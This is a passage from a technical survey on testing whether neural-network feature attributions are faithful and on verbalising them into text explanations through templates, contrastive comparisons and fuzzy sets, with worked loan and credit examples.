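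On the loan network, deleting income and then debt takes the score from 5 to 1 to 0, while deleting debt and then income takes it from 5 to 7 to 0. All four attributions rank income above debt, so they produce the same curves and get the same test score. A test that uses only the order of the inputs cannot distinguish "Debt raised the score" from "Debt lowered the score."

To check a sign, we can use leave-one-out: setting debt to 0 raises the score from 5 to 7, which contradicts a sentence saying that debt supported it. With income at 0, however, debt alone raises the score from 0 to 1:

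| Income | Score without debt | Score with a debt of 1 | Effect of the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Both rows are correct, so the right sign depends on the comparison. A reader will almost certainly take "Debt supported the score" to be about this applicant, whose income is 2, and at that income the sentence is false. The deletion should therefore match the comparison that the sentence implies.

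Two related measures are common for text classifiers. Both start by selecting the most relevant inputs, such as the top few words of a review:

- comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without the selected inputs)
- sufficiency = F(x) − F(only the selected inputs)

A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because the output falls sharply without it, and low sufficiency, because the selection alone preserves the output. If we select only income, comprehensiveness is 5 − 1 = 4 and sufficiency is 5 − 7 = −2. Income passes both tests, but an explanation that mentioned only income would omit the one input that counted against the applicant. Negative sufficiency is a sign of this problem, since it means the inputs left out were lowering the score.

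### Deletion creates unnatural inputs

A picture with black squares or a review with half its words missing may be unlike any training example, as may the mixtures of input and baseline used to compute Shapley values. If the output then drops, the network may have reacted to the unfamiliar input rather than to the missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness, under which an attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes to the input. The attribution must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. According to the paper, gradient methods fail the first condition and deletion-based methods fail the second.

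Researchers have tried several ways around the problem of unfamiliar inputs. For pictures, they can replace a region with a blurred copy, which keeps its colours and removes its texture. For text, *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which perturb tokens partially, because earlier work had found that removing whole tokens measures faithfulness inaccurately. A third approach, ROAR, retrains the network on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but this takes a lot of computation and produces a different network from the one we wanted to explain.

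The choice of replacement for removed words can change the test's result. *ICE* (2026) evaluated attributions for seven language models in six languages and found that in every language the scores depended on how words were removed. The effect also varied with text length. Results differed by 11.8% between removal methods on single sentences from film reviews, but by less than 2.1% on full-length reviews. A deletion score therefore means little unless it is reported with the replacement method and the kind of text.

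### Randomising the weights

An attribution that stays the same when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers cannot be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of them, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

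The plain gradient changed in both tests and passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers were random. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) later confirmed that part of this result came from a programming error, which had kept the heatmaps identical even when the layers near the input were random. With correct code, the heatmaps still did not change when the last layers were randomised.

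Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their heatmaps of a bird still showed its outline after several blocks of layers were randomized, because both methods multiply by the input, which contains the outline. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, but when they kept the signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A verbaliser needs the signs, so the second comparison is the relevant one, and both methods pass it.

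Some of the heatmaps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, so looking at them would not have revealed the failures.

### Why some backward passes ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that the failure extends well beyond guided backpropagation, and they explained it mathematically. The positive-weights-only rule of LRP divides the relevance of each unit into shares that are never negative. Suppose a network has two units in each layer. The class "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first unit and "dog" with all of it on the second. Each layer then passes 60% of a unit's relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one:

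| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the explanations for "cat" and "dog" are almost the same. With shares of 150% and −50%, they would instead move apart, to (4.5, −3.5) for "cat" and (−3.5, 4.5) for "dog".

In general, each backward step with this rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The last layers, which decide between the classes, can then change only the scale or sign of the heatmap. Software usually rescales heatmaps, which removes differences in scale.

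Their experiments agree with the theory. On the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, they compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a random class, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. The affected methods scored close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the positive-weights-only rule gave nearly the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They also started the backward pass from random relevance instead of the real output. Different random starts ended in nearly the same direction with every modified method except DeepLIFT and LRP's basic rule. The alpha-beta rule failed even with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, which allows negative shares.

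Mixing rules, the usual remedy for image networks, only partly helps. Sixt and colleagues tried the basic rule in the fully connected layers at the top and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. On VGG-16, the top layers could then brighten or dim whole regions but not bring out different details within them. On ResNet-50, the problem remained. DeepLIFT avoids it because positive and negative relevance influence each other as they pass down through the layers. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too.

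*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these heatmaps more charitably, as showing the input information that the network used rather than a score for each input. On this reading, a text explanation based on such a heatmap could still report that the network used the animal's face, but not that the face counted for "cat" and against "dog".

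### The reply from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, most of whom had helped to develop LRP, defend the modified methods. They accept that an explanation should change when the weights do, but argue that the size of the change is a poor measure of the explanation's quality.

One reason is that the similarity index is close to its minimum for two unrelated random patterns, so a random heatmap gets an excellent score, and noisy gradients score well for the same reason. Another is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant however the layers above them are randomised. Units with large values also tend to dominate the output even when random weights follow them. In networks with skip connections, which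 carry values past a layer unchanged, the output may also change little. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained correlated with the original ones, and a faithful explanation should then stay similar too.

Binder and colleagues also ran a deletion test on three networks and 1,000 pictures, in which they blurred the 30 regions of each picture that an attribution method rated most relevant. Blurring the regions picked by guided backpropagation and several LRP variants lowered the output substantially more than blurring those picked by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The deletion test favoured methods that the randomisation test had ranked low. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation should serve only as a pass-or-fail test, and they acknowledge that deletion has weaknesses too, since the result depends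 on what replaces the deleted regions.

Their argument about rankings is convincing, but it does not explain the cat and spaniel case, where the weights were intact and only the class had changed.

Some of the same researchers later repaired the test. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two new versions. The first averages the attribution over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. The second randomises all the weights and measures how much more disordered the attribution becomes:

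q = (disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before

Disorder here is the entropy of a histogram of the relevances. It rises as the values spread more evenly over the histogram's bins.

The ranking of ten methods changed considerably under the second version, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the plain gradient. The attributions from all ten changed at least somewhat under the randomisation, so all pass the yes-or-no test, but none did well in absolute terms. In some settings, a random attribution ranked above GradCAM or LRP with the epsilon rule, though by small margins. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests' own reliability from 0 to 1. The old and new versions all scored between 0.52 and 0.74, and the new ones usually scored higher.

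### Planting a known cause

If developers build the training data, they know in advance what a correct attribution should show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) does this with pictures that contain a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the shape, so each label depends on only one object. A heatmap fails if it highlights the other object, or both equally. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The paper concludes that the earlier randomisation results depended partly on the task, and that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

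The same test works for tables. A developer could add a column of random codes to a set of loan records, make the label depend on that column alone and train a network on the altered records. If the network predicts new cases correctly, it must be using the codes, and an attribution that gives most of the relevance to income is wrong. But the artificial task is usually simpler than the real one, so an attribution method that finds a single planted cause may still fail on a network that combines dozens of inputs.

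Some benchmarks treat the outline of an object in an ordinary photograph as if it were a planted cause. *DAVE* (2026), for instance, measures how much of the relevance falls inside a box around the object. But a network trained on ordinary photographs may use the background, such as the leaf under a cabbage butterfly, and a heatmap that correctly shows this gets a lower score.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

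Many users want to know what would happen if an input changed, for example whether a higher income would improve a credit score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP cannot reliably answer such questions for neural networks in general.

The theorems apply to any method that satisfies completeness, as both of these do, and is also linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's relevance depends only on its own function. There are two further assumptions:

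- The input can vary over some interval around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside that interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ReLU networks are.

Suppose a score depends only on income, the baseline income is 0 and the applicant's income is 2. Model A adds 1.5 points per unit of income. Model B adds 4 points for the first unit and subtracts 1 point for each unit after that. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 3 for the applicant, so every complete method gives income a relevance of +3 in both. The attribution therefore can't show whether one more unit of income would raise the score, as in model A, or lower it, as in model B.

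Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any relevance score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both, so models with the same score can behave differently. They consider a user who reads the attribution to judge whether the output rises or falls. They measure the user's rate of correct answers when it rises and when it falls, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives two rates that add up to 1, and no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a higher sum.

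In the loan network, an applicant with income 2 and debt 3 has a score of 4. Adding debt first raises the score from 0 to 3, and adding it after income lowers the score from 7 to 4, so debt's Shapley value is 0. Yet each further unit of debt would raise this applicant's score by one point. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

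A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice, so they also looked at typical cases. In one family of simple curves, the relevance and the slope had different signs at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. On images, every method performed close to guessing.

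All these methods still recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, users can run the model on the altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing one input by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. According to a formula in the paper, five random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when inputs change together, and an example with ten inputs needs about 20,000.

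The theorems also allow sentences that report only the comparison behind the attribution. "Compared with an applicant who has no income, this applicant scores 3 points more" is true of both model A and model B. Checking the claim "A higher income would improve the score" requires running the model separately.

### When attributions disagree

Attribution methods often disagree about the same output, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices that explanations leave unstated, such as the baseline, the way of removing inputs or the number of samples. For example, KernelSHAP's results can vary between runs because of its sampling. Rerunning it shows how large this variation is, and a written explanation should not rank two inputs whose order changes between runs.

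Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that an attribution reflects the network. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms, such as completeness, tend to produce similar attributions, so two such methods may agree because they share assumptions.

Even a perfect method would give unstable explanations when, as is common, two inputs such as income and monthly spending nearly always rise and fall together. Two equally accurate networks, trained from different random starts, may then rely on different inputs. A faithful ranking would put income first for one network and spending first for the other. The ranking could stay the same only by being wrong about one of the networks or declaring a tie. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases,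 and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. A faithful explanation of one particular network is still possible, but a bank that retrains its model every month may send two identical applicants different reasons for the same decision.

### Which methods lead

Dhaini and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer, used here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Four of their measures concern faithfulness: soft comprehensiveness, soft sufficiency, AUC-TP and FAD. AUC-TP and FAD measure how performance falls as the most relevant tokens are removed. The last column below shows plausibility, measured by comparing the attributions with passages that people had marked as reasons for the rating.

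| Method | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Soft sufficiency (lower is better) | AUC-TP (lower is better) | FAD (lower is better) | Match with human reasons (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.251 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.956 | 0.256 |
| Gradient times input | 0.119 | 0.014 | 0.497 | 0.939 | 0.250 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.116 | 0.009 | 0.508 | 0.891 | 0.245 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.510 | 0.882 | 0.247 |
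| Guided backpropagation | 0.096 | 0.013 | 0.503 | 0.905 | 0.250 |
| LIME | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.488 | 0.920 | 0.249 |
| SHAP | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.515 | 0.947 | 0.290 |
| SHAP with interactions | 0.185 | 0.091 | 0.491 | 0.937 | 0.248 |

No method is best on every measure. The gradient is best on both soft measures and worst on FAD. Dhaini and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as the most faithful overall, particularly on the soft measures, but in their table it ranks first only on FAD. SHAP's attributions agree best with human judgments but rank last or second to last on three of the four faithfulness measures. A developer who chose a method because its explanations sounded right would pick SHAP, a poor choice for faithfulness on this model.

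For larger language models, the gaps between methods vary greatly with the task. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the most relevant tokens in one run and recovering them in another, then subtracts the first result from the second. Integrated gradients scored 61.6 on questions about a passage, while the plain gradient scored −3.3. The figures were 11.1 and 0.1 on film reviews, and 14.6 and 10.8 on factual recall. In *ICE*, whether gradients or attention weights scored higher depended on the model and language. Gradients scored 73.4% and attention 59.6% for LFM2 in French, while attention scored 82.7% and gradients 80.4% for Qwen in German.

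For vision transformers, *What Helps—and What Hurts* reports the following deletion scores on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs:

- BiCAM, the paper's own method: 0.382
- AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients: 0.369
- LRP: 0.340
- attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers: 0.269

BiCAM leads AGCAM only slightly, and AGCAM does slightly better when deletion starts with the most important patches. On a two-class task, the top three methods scored between 0.40 and 0.46, while attention rollout scored only 0.15. Attention weights alone are therefore the weakest basis for an explanation here, and the choice among the other three methods matters less.

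Papers that introduce an attribution method usually report that it outperforms the others they test. The papers on BiCAM and layer-wise target propagation do, as does *Contrast-CAT* (2025), which tests its method on Llama-2 and several smaller models. A fairer comparison uses the same images, target class and processing for every method, as *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) does in its benchmark of 13 methods on eight image networks. Small details of the set-up can still distort such comparisons. *HiLRP* (2026) warns that giving a vision transformer pixel values on the wrong scale severely reduces its accuracy and invalidates every attribution computed afterwards.

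Most of these benchmarks test whether a method finds the inputs that matter, but few test whether it correctly identifies the direction of their effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests size and direction separately. It uses 116 features found in a language model by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting hidden activity into more readable parts. The researchers changed each feature and compared the effect with the feature's relevance. For a linear classifier, the relevances from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and −0.05 with its direction, the latter no better than chance. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. When the classifier was a small neural network, SHAP still predicted size moderately well, at 0.28, but no method predicted direction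 reliably. Before a text claims that such a feature raised or lowered an output, its developer should change the feature and check.

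## Choosing what to say and filling sentence templates

An attribution that has passed its tests is a list of numbers. To turn it into text, a developer has to decide how many inputs to name, whether to group them, how to report the ones that counted against the output, whether to include the numbers, and which other outcome to compare the output with. The simplest verbalisers use fixed rules for these decisions and then fill in a template, which is a sentence with blanks, such as "The most important factor was ___."

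### How many inputs to name

The verbaliser v(W, S) of Feldhus and colleagues can be any function that turns words and their relevances into a text, whether it fills in templates or calls a language model. A text that reported every relevance would leave nothing out, but nobody could take it in. Feldhus and colleagues therefore measure how much of the attribution a shorter text keeps:

coverage = Σ |relevance of each word mentioned| / Σ |relevance of every word|

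They give the example "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (−0.31) movie (0.15)". The absolute values add up to 1.35. A text that names "definitely" and "girl" covers 1.06 of this, or 79%, and one that names "definitely" and "movie" covers 0.90, or 67%. In their experiments, however, they counted only positive relevance, so "definitely" and "movie" cover 0.90 out of 1.04, or 87%, and "girl" adds nothing. A text can then score 100% without mentioning any words that count against the prediction.

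Tables of named features raise the same problem. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, trained a neural network on German credit records and used LIME to explain why it refused one applicant. Positive numbers favour giving credit:

| Input | Value | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Current account | in debit | −0.41 |
| Assets | none known | −0.16 |
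| Savings account | less than 100 | −0.15 |
| Housing | free | +0.09 |
| Duration | 24 | −0.08 |
| Credit history | delayed payments | +0.06 |
| Other credit | none | +0.04 |
| Credit value | 4870 | −0.03 |
| Purpose | new car | +0.01 |

Their program mentioned all nine inputs, which they concluded was too much information for readers. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, had instead kept only the smallest set of features that made up more than 75% of the total on each side, positive and negative. Applied to this table, the rule keeps three inputs against the applicant (current account, assets and savings) and two in favour (housing and credit history). A single 75% threshold for both sides together would keep four inputs, with only housing in the applicant's favour.

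Many systems name the three most relevant inputs. This is easy to program, but the share of the total relevance they cover varies from case to case. The top three cover 70% in this table, but would cover only 15% if twenty inputs had equal relevance.

### Searching a text for phrases

Single words often make poor explanations of a text classifier, so Feldhus and colleagues developed two ways of finding longer snippets.

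*Convolution search* slides a window of c words along the text. Inside the window, it tries every way of picking i words, for several values of i from 2 to c − 1. Each choice is a filter of ones and zeros. With c = 5 and i = 3, there are ten filters, such as (1 1 1 0 0). Multiplying a filter by the relevances in the window keeps the relevances of the picked words and sets the rest to zero. The picked words need not be adjacent, so the search can connect "not" and "good" in "not very good".

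*Span search* uses only filters with an unbroken run of ones in the middle, such as (0 1 1 1 0), so it finds phrases of adjacent words.

Both searches produce many candidates. A threshold β, the average relevance of the top n% of words in the text, removes the weak ones. Under *weighted average* scoring, a snippet passes if its average relevance per word is above β. Under *quantile* scoring, that average must also exceed a second threshold, which depends on the standard deviation of the relevances in the text. The program then pools five candidates from each search with the five most relevant single words, joins any that are next to each other and recomputes their coverage. It puts the candidates with the highest coverage into the template.

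The searches add up relevances with their signs, whereas coverage ignores the signs. As a result, a snippet will rarely contain both a strong reason for the prediction and a strong reason against it. "Definitely" and "girl" have more coverage than any other pair in the example, but their relevances sum to only 0.44. That is 0.22 per word, below the β of 0.4 that Feldhus and colleagues report for film reviews, so the pair fails.

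The verbalisations were tested by training a second language model, T5, to guess the classifier's output from them alone. For film reviews, it guessed correctly 92% of the time from a list of the top five words, 89% from span search, 86% from convolution search and 94% from the combined text. For news articles, all four scores were between 87% and 93%. The searches on their own therefore conveyed no more than a plain list of words, although people find phrases more natural to read.

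### Grouping inputs

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how much it matters whether an explanation names a word or a sentence. They had three language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then asked GPT-5-mini to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. A template that named the most relevant sentence of the passage raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. A template that named the most relevant word changed that share by at most 1 point in either direction. Naming three sentences instead of one increased the average gain from 14 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the top evidence in more fluent English, the gain was only about 2 points.

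These results come from a language model acting as the reader, and how well they apply to people is uncertain. In a second test, Hong and Roth trained a small model on the explanations, but it did not show the gains that GPT-5-mini had shown with templates.

Another reason to group features is that a model may spread its weight over several strongly correlated ones, so that each falls below the threshold and the text leaves out what was in effect one important factor. Biran and McKeown therefore suggest combining such features before applying the threshold.

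Grouping can also introduce errors. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides a picture into shapes, estimates a Shapley value for each and adds up the values by category, such as "circular" or "elongated". A template then names up to three categories, as in "mainly supported by a large complex structure". Suppose one circle in a picture has a value of +0.40 and another has −0.45. The total for circles is −0.05, so the program drops the category, even if the first circle supported the prediction more than any other shape.

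The adjective can also be wrong, because the program takes it from the largest shape in the category rather than the most relevant one. If a small circle has a relevance of +0.40 and a large circle +0.01, the program will attribute the prediction to "a large circular structure". The rules do not prevent either error, although Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that their rules keep the text strictly faithful to the Shapley values.

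### Reporting reasons against the output

The MorphoSHAP program discards every category with a negative total. If none is left, it prints that the background context was the main support. Nobody has measured that support, because the background stays in every altered picture and never gets its own relevance. Prabhakaran and colleagues also describe a better template, which adds a "while" clause giving the strongest evidence against the prediction.

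Biran and McKeown go further and give each feature a role. Their method is for linear models, or for a linear approximation of a network around one input. It compares two quantities for feature i, with weight θᵢ and value xᵢ:

- effect = θᵢ × xᵢ
- importance = θᵢ × the average value of feature i among training examples of the predicted class

A feature's effect is its contribution to this particular prediction, and its importance is its usual contribution. A feature with a high positive value for both is *normal evidence*. If only the effect is high, the feature is *exceptional evidence*, which may make a reader suspicious of the prediction. If only the importance is high, the feature is *missing evidence*. Features with a strongly negative effect are *counter-evidence*. Each of these four roles has five interchangeable sentence templates.

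Mentioning missing evidence fills a gap in an explanation that measuring coverage does not reveal. Suppose a linear model gives income a weight of 3, and approved applicants have an average income of 2. For an approved applicant with no income, the importance of income is 6 (3 × 2) and its effect is 0 (3 × 0). An attribution with a baseline of zero gives income no relevance, so a program that selects the most relevant inputs will leave it out, even though most readers would want to know that the model approved someone without an income.

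Biran and McKeown tested their texts on 33 crowd workers, who had to decide whether to buy shares based on a classifier's prediction. Workers who saw only the prediction made the right choice 24% of the time, those who also saw the text 29%, and those who saw the text and a chart 32%. The increase is encouraging, but all three groups did worse than chance.

### Whether to give figures

Forrest and colleagues generated their text in three stages that are common in language generation: choosing the content and its order, choosing the words, and applying the grammar with a program called SimpleNLG. The text began with the total influence towards refusing credit (81%) and towards giving it (19%). It then attributed 40% of the decision to the current account and listed the remaining inputs as important or minor influences.

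The percentages are shares of the total absolute relevance. The negative relevances in the table add up to 0.84 and the positive ones to 0.20, and 0.84 out of 1.03 is 81%. A reader could easily mistake "81% to refuse" for the network's confidence. The figure also doesn't show how close the decision was, which depends on the distance between the network's score and its cut-off. In the loan network from earlier, the Shapley values of +5.5 and −0.5 give a share of 92% in favour, whether the bank requires a score of 2 or 4.9.

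In an online survey, 23 people saw this text and 16 saw the table. The text group felt they understood the decision better (4.35 against 3.63 out of 5) and more firmly rejected the suggestion that it had been close. Forrest and colleagues counted rejecting that suggestion as the correct answer. The table group was better at identifying the inputs that favoured the applicant, with 90% correct against 64%. The text listed these inputs at the end, among the minor influences. The survey covered only one decision, so the differences may depend on that case.

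The text also reported that delayed payments had counted in the applicant's favour. LIME did return this result, though it sounds like a mistake. A template passes on such odd results unchanged, so a reader can question the network or the attribution method.

Biran and McKeown leave out numbers, citing earlier research in which people were more satisfied with words such as "high" or "strong". Participants in the study by Feldhus and colleagues were also lukewarm about numerical scores. But if an explanation uses words, someone has to decide how large a value counts as "strong". If it includes numbers, the safest are differences in the model's output, with a statement of what is being compared.

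### Choosing the other outcome

The question "Why did the bank approve this application?" can mean "rather than refuse it" or "rather than pass it to a member of staff". A contrastive explanation answers one of these by attributing the difference between two scores:

score of the actual outcome − score of the alternative

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) computes such explanations with LRP and with gradient times input. For gradient times input, this is the same as subtracting one attribution from the other. An invented example with three outcomes shows how much the alternative matters:

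| Input | Approve | Refer to staff | Refuse | Approve − refer | Approve − refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +5 | +4.5 | −3 | +0.5 | +8 |
| Savings | +2 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +1 |

Income is the main reason the bank approved the application rather than refusing it, and savings are the main reason for approving it rather than referring it to staff. The sentence "The bank approved the application mainly because of the income" would therefore mislead an applicant who wanted to know why no member of staff had looked at the application.

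With many classes, developers may prefer to contrast the prediction with all the others at once. LRP gives high relevance to pixels on strong edges whatever the class, so *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) constructs a "virtual class" to represent the other classes and subtracts its heatmap from that of the prediction. But *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example of a small network where the penalties from two other classes together reduce the decisive unit's relevance to zero, and the wrong input gets the credit. Contrasting the prediction with a single alternative avoids combining penalties and is easier to put into a sentence. If the reader has not named an alternative, the class with the second-highest score is a sensible choice.

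### Explaining by analogy with training examples

People often justify a classification by pointing to a similar case. Croce, Rossini and Basili use LRP to generate such explanations in *Explaining non-linear Classifier Decisions within Kernel-based Deep Architectures* (2018). One of their networks sorts questions by the kind of answer they require, such as a number, a location or a person. Its only inputs are 500 numbers that measure how similar the question is, in grammar and meaning, to each of 500 training questions, called landmarks. Because each input corresponds to one landmark, LRP gives every landmark a relevance score.

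The program then builds the explanation as follows:

1. It selects the few landmarks with the highest positive and the lowest negative relevance.
2. It keeps those whose own class fits their sign. To support a prediction, a landmark with positive relevance must belong to the predicted class, and one with negative relevance must belong to another class.
3. It fills in a template: the question belongs to the class because it is similar to the landmark. If no landmark qualifies, the text gives the class and adds "but I don't know why".

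For example, the network classified "What year did Oklahoma become a state?" as asking for a number, and the explanation compared it to the landmark "The film Jaws was made in what year?" A *basic* explanation uses one landmark, and a *multiplicative* one uses several. A *contrastive* explanation adds a dissimilar landmark from another class.

Three annotators rated 300 of these explanations, half of them for wrong classifications. Croce and colleagues converted each rating into a probability that the classification was right, from 0.95 for "very good" to 0.05 for "incoherent". They then computed how much information the annotators had gained relative to a starting probability of 0.5. A "very good" rating adds log₂(0.95/0.5) = 0.93 bits, the maximum, if the classification is correct and subtracts the same amount if it is wrong.

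| Explanation | Questions | Commands to a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Multiplicative | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Contrastive | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The second column comes from a similar network that labels the parts of spoken commands, such as the object to be moved. Extra landmarks made little difference in either task.

In a follow-up, *Auditing Deep Learning processes through Kernel-based Explanatory Models* (Croce, Rossini and Basili, 2019), annotators accepted or rejected each decision based on its explanation. They were right in 85% to 89% of cases for questions and 88% to 93% for commands. Bad analogies helped annotators spot errors. In the earlier study, the network had misclassified a question about the value of Mexican pesos as a request for a description. The explanation compared it to "What is the Bernoulli Principle?", and every annotator called this incoherent.

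Both scores probably overstate what the explanations contribute. Anyone who reads the Oklahoma question can tell that it asks for a number, so the annotators did not really start from a probability of 0.5. The scores also don't measure faithfulness. The network classified "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?" as asking for a number, by analogy with a question about the population of Mozambique. The analogy is convincing and may well reflect how the network reached its answer, but the correct label was "entity".

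The choice of comparison also matters. One explanation was that "What is angiotensin?" does not ask for a number because it differs from a question about Einstein's IQ, which is true but uninformative. Croce and colleagues note that a contrast with a more likely class would have been more helpful.

The follow-up also shows that a landmark need not be the training example most similar to the input, because its relevance depends on the network's weights as well as on its similarity. For a question about the name of John F. Kennedy's wife, the landmark was "What was Darth Vader's son named?" The phrase "because it is similar to" is therefore not quite accurate, and the later templates use "since it recalls me of" instead. The method requires a network whose inputs are similarities to training examples, and most networks do not take such inputs.

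### What templates get right and what they leave out

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a study of language models that list the information they relied on, distinguishes two errors. A *false attribution* credits something that had no influence, and an *omission* leaves out something that did. If a template's blanks are filled by copying names and signs from an attribution, any false attribution in the explanation must come from the original attribution or from the template's fixed wording, as with MorphoSHAP's background sentence.

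It is easy to overlook how a template's fixed wording affects the strength of its claim. Feldhus and colleagues list "important for this prediction" and "caused the model to predict this outcome" as variants of the same template, although the second makes a much stronger claim. Since a program has a limited number of templates, a developer can read them all before anyone uses them. Software can then check every finished text by comparing the names, signs and order in the blanks with the attribution. Filling templates is also fast. Feldhus and colleagues generated texts for 25,000 film reviews in less than two minutes on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to compute the attributions.

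Templates produce monotonous text. Feldhus and colleagues concede that their texts are repetitive and will not satisfy lay readers on their own. Biran and McKeown vary theirs by choosing among paraphrases and by halving the probability of a connecting phrase each time the program uses it. This makes the text less mechanical but adds no information.

Omissions are more serious, because a template text can mislead even when every word is correct. Suppose that in a credit network, income has a relevance of +3, savings have +2, and 20 small details of the applicant's account, such as single late payments, have −0.3 each. The total is 5 − 6 = −1, so the score is below the baseline and the bank refuses the loan. A template that names the top two inputs produces "Income and savings influenced the score most, and both raised it," which is true but doesn't explain the refusal.

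The two inputs hold only 5 of 11 points of absolute relevance, so coverage is 45%, which is low enough to be a warning. Counting only positive relevance gives 100%. Listing the details one by one would be impractical, because it would take 16 of them to pass 75% of the negative relevance. Instead, the program can add up everything it has not mentioned and report the sum whenever it is large or has the opposite sign: "Twenty smaller items, mostly late payments, together lowered the score by 6."

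## Summarising attributions with fuzzy sets

A fixed cut-off is a poor way to decide which influences a template should call "strong". In the credit example, assets accounted for 15.5% of the total absolute relevance and savings for 14.6%, so a cut-off at 15% would make assets a strong influence and savings a weak one, although the two are almost equal. Fuzzy logic replaces the cut-off with a gradual transition. It can also summarise thousands of attributions in one sentence, whereas the templates so far describe one output at a time.

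### Fuzzy sets and membership functions

Lotfi Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965) introduced sets to which an object can belong to a degree, whereas an ordinary set either contains an object or does not. A membership function, written μ, gives each object a number from 0 (not in the set) to 1 (fully in it). For the set of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggests a membership of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He calls such a function precise but subjective, since different people might choose different values.

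For the credit example, a developer could let "strong" rise in a straight line from 0 at a share of 10% to 1 at a share of 50%:

μ(share) = (share − 10%) / 40%

The current account, with a share of 40%, is then strong to a degree of 0.75, assets to 0.14 and savings to 0.11. These degrees reflect the vagueness of the word "strong". They are not probabilities, because we know exactly how large the current account's influence is.

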